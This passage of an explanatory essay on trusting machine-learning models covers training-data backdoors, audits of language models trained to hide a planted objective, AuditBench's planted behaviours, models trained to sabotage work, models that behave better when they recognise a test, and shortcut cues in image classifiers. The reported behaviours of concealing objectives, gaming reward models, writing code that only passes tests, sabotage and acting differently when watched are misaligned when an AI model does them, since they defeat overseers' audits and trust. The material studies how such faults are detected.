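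A recent preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), sets a limit on what attackers can hide if they can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Training a model to recognise a trigger is itself a way of learning the trigger from examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule that identifies the trigger. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker couldn't have installed it that way.

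This argument does not apply to the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because they enter through the random numbers. Nor does it apply to backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault usually doesn't have. Kaneko treats getting these examples as a separate problem.

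The bank has some defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly. This takes a lot of resources and works only if the bank is buying computing power and already knows which training method it wants. The bank could instead add random noise to each application before scoring it, to mask small alterations, but it would need to know roughly how large the alterations are. Training the model a little further does not reliably remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of theirs survive it.

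All of this concerns a trainer who wants to deceive. When a model depends by accident on a sensor that gave no signal during testing, nobody has hidden the fault, so trying unusual inputs is much more likely to expose it.

### Does trust require looking inside?

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run a model at will is both. This sounds like the opposite of what Shakhovska and colleagues claim, but their testers have different powers. Shen sets out a ladder of access:

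| Level | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only in a limited way |
| 2 | Can run it at will on any input, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Can also see how it works |

The separation theorem applies to a tester with a fixed sample, who has less than level 2 access, while Shen's claim is about testers with level 2 access, who can switch the dormant input on.

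Shen's argument, like Jacovi and colleagues', starts from a contract. The contract specifies the data the model will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. These terms all concern the model's behaviour, so someone who can run it on any data and any task can measure whether it succeeds and doesn't need to inspect its internals. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.

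Shen concedes that level 2 access is sufficient only in principle and that testing may take enormous effort. No feasible amount of testing can detect a cryptographic backdoor. He could reply that inspection may also miss it, which is true for the model classes that Goldwasser and colleagues studied. But then neither kind of access is sufficient for anyone with limited time, and the bank has to consider who trained the model and how.

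Shen argues that testing is necessary by comparing models with software and medicine. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they have to test a long one. A drug needs trials, however convincing the theory behind it. The argument is persuasive for complicated models but fails for simple ones, as Shen more or less admits. Anyone who reads model B's formula can predict what it will do with brokers without running it.

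He also grants that inspection can need less data than testing and is especially good at revealing failures. The bank can see from the weight of 8, before it receives any broker applications, that model B will misjudge them. A sound loan model is very unlikely to have a large weight on brokers, so finding one is strong evidence against the model. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence that a model is sound, because an inspector can easily overlook a fault in a complicated model, so unsound models will often pass.

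Some philosophers defend opaque systems on different grounds. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people should trust the results of a computer simulation when the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow all its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from expert knowledge, the simulation's past successes and failures, checks on the program, and tests that vary its assumptions. Durán later extended this view, computational reliabilism, to algorithms more generally. He calls it externalist because the justification doesn't depend on what anyone can show about the algorithm's inner workings. In a paper on medical AI quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Jongsma write that transparency alone isn't sufficient reason to trust a black box.

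The medical version of the argument is probably the strongest. London (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a system, or the expert using it, needs a causal model to justify a diagnosis by the principles of medicine. Medicine often lacks such a model. London argues that where causal knowledge is this incomplete, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and verify its accuracy. A hospital that insisted on explanations might reject an accurate system in favour of one whose explanations are merely plausible.

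Models A and B are a problem for reliabilism because they have the same record, but only A remains reliable once broker applications arrive. A reliabilist can reply that relying on B for those applications was never justified, because B was never reliable for them. That may be philosophically correct, but it doesn't help a bank choose between the models today. Deliberate variation, which Durán and Formanek include among their sources of evidence, would help because it means trying inputs that the record lacks. Reliabilism is much more defensible when it requires such testing than when it rests on a good average score.

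Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build models that people can follow from the start, instead of choosing between trusting a black box and explaining it. An explanation added afterwards can't match the original model perfectly, or it would be the original model, so it may leave out the part that matters. In a model like B, anyone can read the weight of 8. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and says that most people don't even try to build an interpretable model. In one of its examples, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires.

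Shen replies that black boxes have produced the best results on many important tasks, and that a black box is more trustworthy than a transparent model if it fulfils the contract better. Whether black boxes do perform better has to be checked for each task. Rudin may well be right that interpretable models do just as well at scoring loans from a dozen inputs, but nobody has an interpretable model that can hold a conversation nearly as well as a large language model.

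People can also miss a fault in a transparent model. The poisoned Telegram classifier was linear, and its owner could look up the weight of each of its 6,000 inputs. But few people would read 6,000 weights, and most of the inputs were fragments of words. Shen cites experiments in which people were worse at correcting a model's mistakes when the model was interpretable, possibly because they thought they understood it.

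Lenders in the United States have a separate reason to prefer a model they can interpret. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to identify the main factors behind a credit score when they refuse credit, even if there is strong evidence that the model is accurate.

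## A model trained to conceal its objective

While a loan model applies one formula to every applicant, a large language model can usually handle a request in several ways. Its users therefore need to know its propensity, meaning which of those ways it tends to use, as well as what it can do. Researchers can measure a propensity from behaviour when the model displays it openly. This is much harder when the model has learned to hide it or behaves differently in tests.

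### Scoring a propensity

More ability never makes a model worse at a task, but a tendency can hurt its performance by being too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al.) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is correct. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both get the question wrong even if they can do the arithmetic.

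Each question therefore has an ideal band, the range of the propensity within which a model is likely to answer correctly. On a scale of risk aversion where −3 is reckless and 3 is very cautious, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. The chance of success is

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − low)) × σ(a(high − θ))

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), θ is the model's propensity, and low and high are the ends of the band. The number a sets how steeply the chance of success falls at the ends, and A scales the peak to 1. The first σ is close to 0 when the model has far too little of the propensity, and the second is close to 0 when it has far too much. If a is 1.65, a model at −1 is certain to get the gambling question right, one at 1 has a 54% chance and one at 3 has a 4% chance. If high is infinite, the second σ equals 1 and the formula becomes the usual S-shaped curve for ability.

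A model's score is the θ that makes its right and wrong answers most probable. The researchers scored twelve models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being extraverted, and giving opinions on things one doesn't know about (ultracrepidarianism). They wrote about 250 easy questions for each propensity, so that a wrong answer would rarely be due to lack of ability, and GPT-4.1 rated the bands. They also instructed each model to show each propensity at seven levels, from one extreme to the other. The measured score correlated at 0.9 or higher with the instructed level in 37 of the 48 model-propensity pairs. The method worked worst for extraversion, where one model's correlation was only 0.12. Because the researchers knew which level they had instructed each model to show, the high correlations are good evidence that the scores usually track a real tendency.

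The scores would be more useful if they improved predictions on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained assessors on the ADeLe demand ratings for 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the supplied text. Adding each question's rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC from 0.676 to 0.694. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.0015 on familiar material, a gain that could be due to chance, and by 0.019 on benchmarks left out of training.

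These gains are small and are only indirect evidence for the scores. The assessors receive ratings of the questions but never the model's own θ, so they don't test whether a propensity measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another. Most exam questions also give propensities little chance to affect the answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they have not yet tested.

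### An objective planted in training

All of those models displayed the propensity in their answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment on a model that had learned to hide a propensity.

Developers often train a chatbot with a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers in place of human raters. The scores contain errors, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not this helped the user. They first trained it on invented documents about the errors that reward models make, according to a research summary by the United Nations University (UNU). They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One was that reward models supposedly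 give higher scores to Python code that names its variables in an unusual style, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

The model later exploited errors it had only read about, which is the main reason to think it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of bad habits. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal the objective when anyone asked.

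Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features. People can try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

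Four teams are too few to show that white-box evidence succeeds where black-box evidence fails. If one team was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with only black-box access. The other three teams had both the model's internals and its training data. The training data may have helped more, because it included documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. A model that picks up a bad objective by accident probably won't come with such documents.

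Anthropic later repeated the investigation with AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may slightly overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic developed them on the same task.

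The sparse autoencoder and semantic search of the training data were key to the agents' success. In one investigation, white-box evidence from the model's internal features led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this with black-box evidence, by talking to the model.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model provides little evidence for comparing methods. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours they planted in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model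 not to disclose it.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Black-box: the model continues a piece of raw text | 58.0% |
| Black-box: the model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
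| Black-box: the auditor writes the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| White-box: the auditor pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three black-box results in the table, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts for each tool. Without these prompts, the tools did no better than chat.

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure. The best black-box tools outperformed the white-box tools even on the easiest models.

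This looks like the reverse of the four teams' result, but the auditors in the two experiments worked under different conditions. Those in *AuditBench* could not search the training data, which had been so useful to the four teams. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, also appear in ordinary conversation, so an auditor can notice them just by chatting with the model. The helper model also gave the black-box tools an advantage that had little to do with the kind of evidence they collected. When text continuation was left to the agents themselves, they never tried it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

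Most of the white-box tools read the activations produced by 50 general questions. A behaviour that appears only when a user claims to work at Anthropic may not show up in those activations, and none of the white-box tools helped find it. With the tool that generates the user's side of the conversation, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it. The gradient check on the poisoned Telegram model missed the planted phrase for a similar reason.

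The agents also had trouble interpreting their evidence. One model had learned to write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

White-box tools do better when the auditor knows what kind of thing to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to keep specific secrets, such as a keyword or the user's gender. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested a white-box tool on these models. The tool is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and they report that it matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tasks that involved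 uncovering such secrets. In *AuditBench*, where the auditor also had to guess what kind of thing was hidden, the same kind of tool was one of the two best white-box tools but did worse than the best black-box ones.

The agents' success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, they found 51.3% of behaviours planted through documents with weaker training against disclosure, but only 22.2% of those planted through conversations with stronger training. In the second group, no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 percentage points. As Sheshadri and colleagues say, nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a hidden objective of its own.

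The success rate also leaves out false alarms on sound models, and an auditor with ten guesses may well produce some.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit, and Bowman had two hours to judge the five models from the results. He judged all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other two.

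All of this evidence was black-box. The automated agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise an audit might behave well until it was over.

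### When a model recognises a test

Language models can often detect that they are being tested. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often identify their purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them represent tests and real use differently in their activations. These models therefore have the information they would need to behave differently in tests, but the finding doesn't establish that they do.

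If behaviour does depend on that information, being in a test works like the loan model's broker input, which had one value throughout testing and another in use. Suppose an unsound model would misbehave in one situation in ten, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in 1% of them and has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. A sound model always passes, so a clean record is about 20 times as probable from a sound model as from an unsound one. If the unsound model recognises 99% of tests, equally strong evidence requires about 3,000 tests. If it recognises every test, the likelihood ratio is 1 and further tests of that kind add no evidence. Real tests are also not independent, because a clue that identifies one as a test may appear in all of them.

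Some models behave differently when told they are being tested or monitored. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut, which the model took in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Ray, Srivastava and colleagues compared ten mostly older models, as Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. Telling the models that their answers might be monitored changed how often they followed a rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

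Test results can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI cites. They compared how six models behaved in a test of respecting warnings with how the same models behaved in similar real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

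The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success depended most on what they thought was being tested. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite response. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was only six models. Still, a developer can't correct for test recognition simply by assuming that every model is somewhat worse in use than in testing.

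### Checking the activations

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in its models' activations, and has done so in two ways.

One approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested and see what changes. Researchers find the pattern of activations that distinguishes situations that look like tests from those that don't, then weaken that pattern during the usual behavioural audit. This is equivalent to switching the broker input, and it doesn't require a test realistic enough to fool the model. Anthropic did this in 2025 before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model had become increasingly aware of tests during training.

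In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set the model up, and had little effect on the other evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes this result from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports much the same result, with little effect on deception or power-seeking.

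The Opus 4.6 card offers two explanations for the increase. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the audits suggest. Alternatively, it may spot misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, in which case it would be just as careful with a real request of that kind. A third possibility is that suppression disturbs something else. In *AuditBench*, models whose activations had been pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have. The small effect on deception is reassuring only if the researchers weakened the right pattern enough. According to thezvi, the intervention reduced the model's stated recognition of being tested more than its unstated recognition.

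The other way is to read the activations and leave them alone. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each audit conversation, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this recognition is connected to a definite choice the model made. The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2 appear in a critique of its system card by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

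| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

If the readings are right, recognising a test affected what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of the conversations meant to show how it behaves in general. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this made its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because no one can adjust the audit's results using that percentage alone. Anthropic could compare misbehaviour in those conversations with misbehaviour in the rest, but the two groups probably contain different kinds of scenario. It would be better to run the same scenarios with the recognition active and then suppressed, provided that the researchers also weakened some unrelated patterns to see how much the intervention itself disturbs the model.

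## Image classifiers that relied on irrelevant cues

A model can acquire a hidden weakness without anyone planting it. An image classifier learns whatever features of its training pictures go with each label, including some that have nothing to do with the labelled object. If the test pictures come from the same collection, those irrelevant cues also predict the test labels, so the classifier still scores well. Researchers call this reliance on irrelevant cues a shortcut, or a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

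Engineers often use relevance maps, also called saliency maps, to look for shortcuts. These colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. The usual methods need the model's weights, activations or gradients, so the maps are white-box evidence.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The older classifier used Fisher vectors, which summarise the local patterns in a photograph as a list of numbers, and fed them to a linear classifier. The researchers scored both on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. The network scored 72.1% across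 all categories and the older classifier 60.0%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

For horse photographs, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a source tag, a line of text showing where the picture came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when the collection became a standard benchmark.

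The researchers computed these maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score for "horse" and works backwards through the model. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j. The fraction is unit i's share of the total input to unit j. The total relevance stays the same at every step, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

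In an invented example, the score for "horse" is 4, with one unit contributing 3 and another 1. The first unit gets 90% of its input from the tag and 10% from the horse, and the second gets 20% from the tag and 80% from the horse. The tag's relevance is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9 and the horse's is 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, so nearly three-quarters of the score comes from the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this interpretation by changing the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and it no longer recognised a horse it had previously identified. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network. These tests provide black-box evidence, like switching the loan model's broker input. The map helped the researchers choose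 which of the many thousands of pixels to change.

Neural networks can learn the same shortcut. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), researchers trained a different network on the PASCAL photographs, and its relevance map for a horse picture also highlighted the tag.

### The chest X-ray models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. A model could therefore identify the COVID-19 X-rays from any consistent difference between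 the two sources, such as the style of the lettering. Their second dataset seemed less likely to have this problem, because all its X-rays came from one region of Spain.

Models trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources. DeGrave and colleagues report that this fell to 0.70 and 0.76 when each model was tested on the dataset it had not been trained on. The models therefore lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing (0.5), and simpler models lost as much.

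The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without the disease, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only 4 of those raised the estimate more. For the patient with the disease, the estimate fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so the model must have also relied on other cues.

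A pneumonia model had shown a similar weakness in 2018. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.931 on X-rays from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data and 0.815 at a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system would have scored 0.861 on the first test. The language model forecasts had the same pooling problem.

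The horse and COVID-19 classifiers are no longer current. They show what a map can reveal, but they provide little evidence of how often current classifiers rely on irrelevant cues.

### Evidence against competence and evidence for it

Confirmation that a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue is strong evidence that it will do badly where the cue is missing. A competent horse classifier would rarely label a photograph of a Ferrari as a horse because it contained a line of text. This evidence doesn't count against the classifier on photographs that have the tag, where the shortcut works, and it doesn't show how much worse the classifier will do without the tag. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier can't have scored 80.5% from the tag alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it also used the horse and rider, and the wooden hurdles at riding events. Only a test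 on other photographs could measure the drop in its performance, as the second dataset did for the X-ray models.

People also have to judge whether a cue is irrelevant, and that depends on where they plan to use the classifier. The older classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and when researchers tested it on a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the image "aeroplane". Water is a reasonable cue for boats in a harbour, but not in a dry dock.

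A map that highlights a sensible region is much weaker evidence *for* competence. It shows where the influential pixels are but not what the model computes from them. A classifier might highlight the lungs because it detects disease there, or because X-rays from one hospital are slightly sharper than those from another. The second possibility is realistic, since *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which patients had the disease. If 90% of competent models and 60% of incompetent ones produce maps centred on the lungs (these figures are also invented), such a map has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

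Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that learned to play the video game *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Its relevance maps highlighted the ball, the paddle and the tunnel it was digging through the bricks, which are what a skilled player would watch. But the network also had a flaw that no one would have expected from these maps. If it lost a ball while the paddle was too far to one side, it kept trying to move further that way and didn't start the next ball. It usually escaped only because the researchers made it choose a random move 10% of the time.

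Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that trust should come from experts verifying a system's predictions, not from maps or other attempts to explain a black box afterwards, although they accept that such explanations can help with debugging. The X-ray study partly supports this view, because testing on the second dataset exposed the problem before anyone looked at a map. But DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. For example, networks could tell a patient's sex from X-rays at both old and new hospitals. If more men than women had the disease in both places, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test. Shortcuts of this kind may even have contributed to the models' scores of 0.70 and 0.76.

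### Do the maps depend on the model at all?

A saliency map can look convincing without having much to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two checks for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and computes the map again. The second retrains the model on randomly shuffled labels. Both remove what the model had learned about the real labels, so a map that explains this learning should change too.

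The invented horse score can illustrate the first check. Suppose someone resets the weights of the last layer at random, and the two units that contributed 3 and 1 now contribute 1 and 3. The tag's relevance becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.5 and the horse's becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.5. The brightest region moves from the tag to the horse, so relevance propagation passes in this small case. A method that only traces the edges in the photograph would fail, because it would outline the lettering and the horse exactly as before. Its map is equally probable whatever the model has learned, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

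Some widely used methods failed in much this way, including guided backpropagation, which produces especially crisp pictures. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a classifier's reliance on irrelevant cues that the researchers had added to its training data. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every picture in one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as reliant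 if it reclassified more than 85% of these into the cue's class, and as sound if it reclassified fewer than 10%.

They then compared the maps from four methods, using a similarity score on which unrelated pictures get almost 0 and identical ones get 1. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
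|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: similarity between the two models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that an engineer who already suspects the tag can see the maps highlight it on X-rays that have one. But the second row shows that the maps highlight the tag nearly as much when the model doesn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more for the sound model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

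These false alarms also weaken a highlighted tag as evidence against a model's competence, so a highlight is only a reason to run a test. Changing the picture is far more informative. By the researchers' definitions, a model that relies on the tag is more than 8.5 times as likely as a sound one to switch class when someone adds the tag to a randomly chosen picture.

The third row concerns an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps won't alert her. The results don't obviously support this, because three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar for the two models. But she has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps wouldn't lead her to look for a hospital tag. Her difficulty resembles the one in the theorem on dormant inputs, because the cue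 is missing from every picture she examines. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about that cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept, such as a hospital tag, affects a model's output. The user supplies example pictures of the concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms. It didn't detect the blur, and it can only test for concepts that the user supplies. In a study with 200 people, participants who didn't know about the cue gave the model that relied on it a median rating of 3 out of 5 for deployment when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw none. The explanations raised some doubt but didn't lead these participants to reject the model. Only participants who knew about possible cues and used TCAV rejected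 it, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some of these methods may be effective for unknown cues. The horse tag is a counterexample of sorts, since nobody suspected it before the maps revealed it. They could reveal it because a fifth of the horse photographs contained it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a second unsuspected cue by automatically grouping similar maps. Their neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips of plain blue that software had added at the borders to make the photographs square. People who had looked through the maps for all 20 categories had missed it. So maps can reveal an unsuspected cue if it appears in the pictures and occupies a definite place, and if someone examines enough maps.

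### Newer methods

Since 2025, researchers have tried to find cues without asking the user to name them first. Sparse autoencoders, which auditors used on the language model with the hidden objective, also work on image models. *BlueGlass* (2025) used one on an object detector and found a feature that was active for pictures of hands. The feature was linked to predictions of knives and mobile phones, even when these were absent or unclear. Someone still had to work out what the feature represented by looking at the pictures that activated it most.

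*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates more of this. It traces which internal concepts influence a class and flags those the model relies on but that rarely appear with the class in unbiased pictures. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds. The comparison needs pictures that show the class without the cue, so a collection in which every horse picture had a tag would not reveal that the model relied on the tag.

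*S²COPE* (2026) reports detection rates on 29,967 pictures of skin lesions, in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless lesions. Without any hint, the method generated concepts such as "green circular patch". The researchers then used these concepts to filter out pictures with patches. They caught 83.4% of those pictures, and 95.5% of the pictures they flagged had a patch. However, they chose which groups of concepts to filter on using labels that showed where the patches were. The rates therefore measure how well the method finds pictures with a *known* cue, not how often it would alert someone to an unknown one.

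Finding the patches also didn't fix the classifier. Before the filtering, pasting a patch beside a malignant lesion that it had classified correctly made it misclassify the lesion 74.9% of the time. After retraining on the filtered pictures, it still did so 59.9% of the time.

Concept methods can also rely on irrelevant cues. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes, the small classifiers researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations, often score well while relying on something that tends to accompany the concept. A probe for "hospital tag" might instead respond to the dark corner where tags usually appear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting such correlations as a significant challenge. It reports that sparse autoencoders show promise when the cue is simple but often fail on out-of-distribution data.

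This work narrows the 2022 finding but doesn't overturn it. A tool can now show users a cue they didn't suspect, but they still have to pick it out from many harmless concepts and realise that it is irrelevant. A direct test would give people a mixture of sound models and models that rely on irrelevant cues, without telling them about the cues, then count how often they named the right cue and how often they wrongly flagged a sound model.

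## Checking whether a language model uses its usual mechanism

Some researchers try to find out what a model computes from its input, which relevance maps don't show. If a model solves a kind of problem by a sound procedure, and uses the same procedure when the problem takes an unfamiliar form, its answer is probably still right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test of individual answers. Their test is the most direct attempt so far to get white-box evidence that a model is competent in a particular situation.

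The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from Meta. In their simplest task, Llama reads two bounds and an item's price, all between $0 and $20, and says whether the price lies between the bounds. It gets 96% of these questions right. When the researchers replace the dollar sign with £ (which the paper calls a lira sign), its accuracy falls to 91%, although the comparison is the same. They wanted to predict which of the answers about pounds were wrong.

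### Two comparisons and a swap

A simple program could solve the price task with two comparisons:

P = (price > lower bound)

Q = (price < upper bound)

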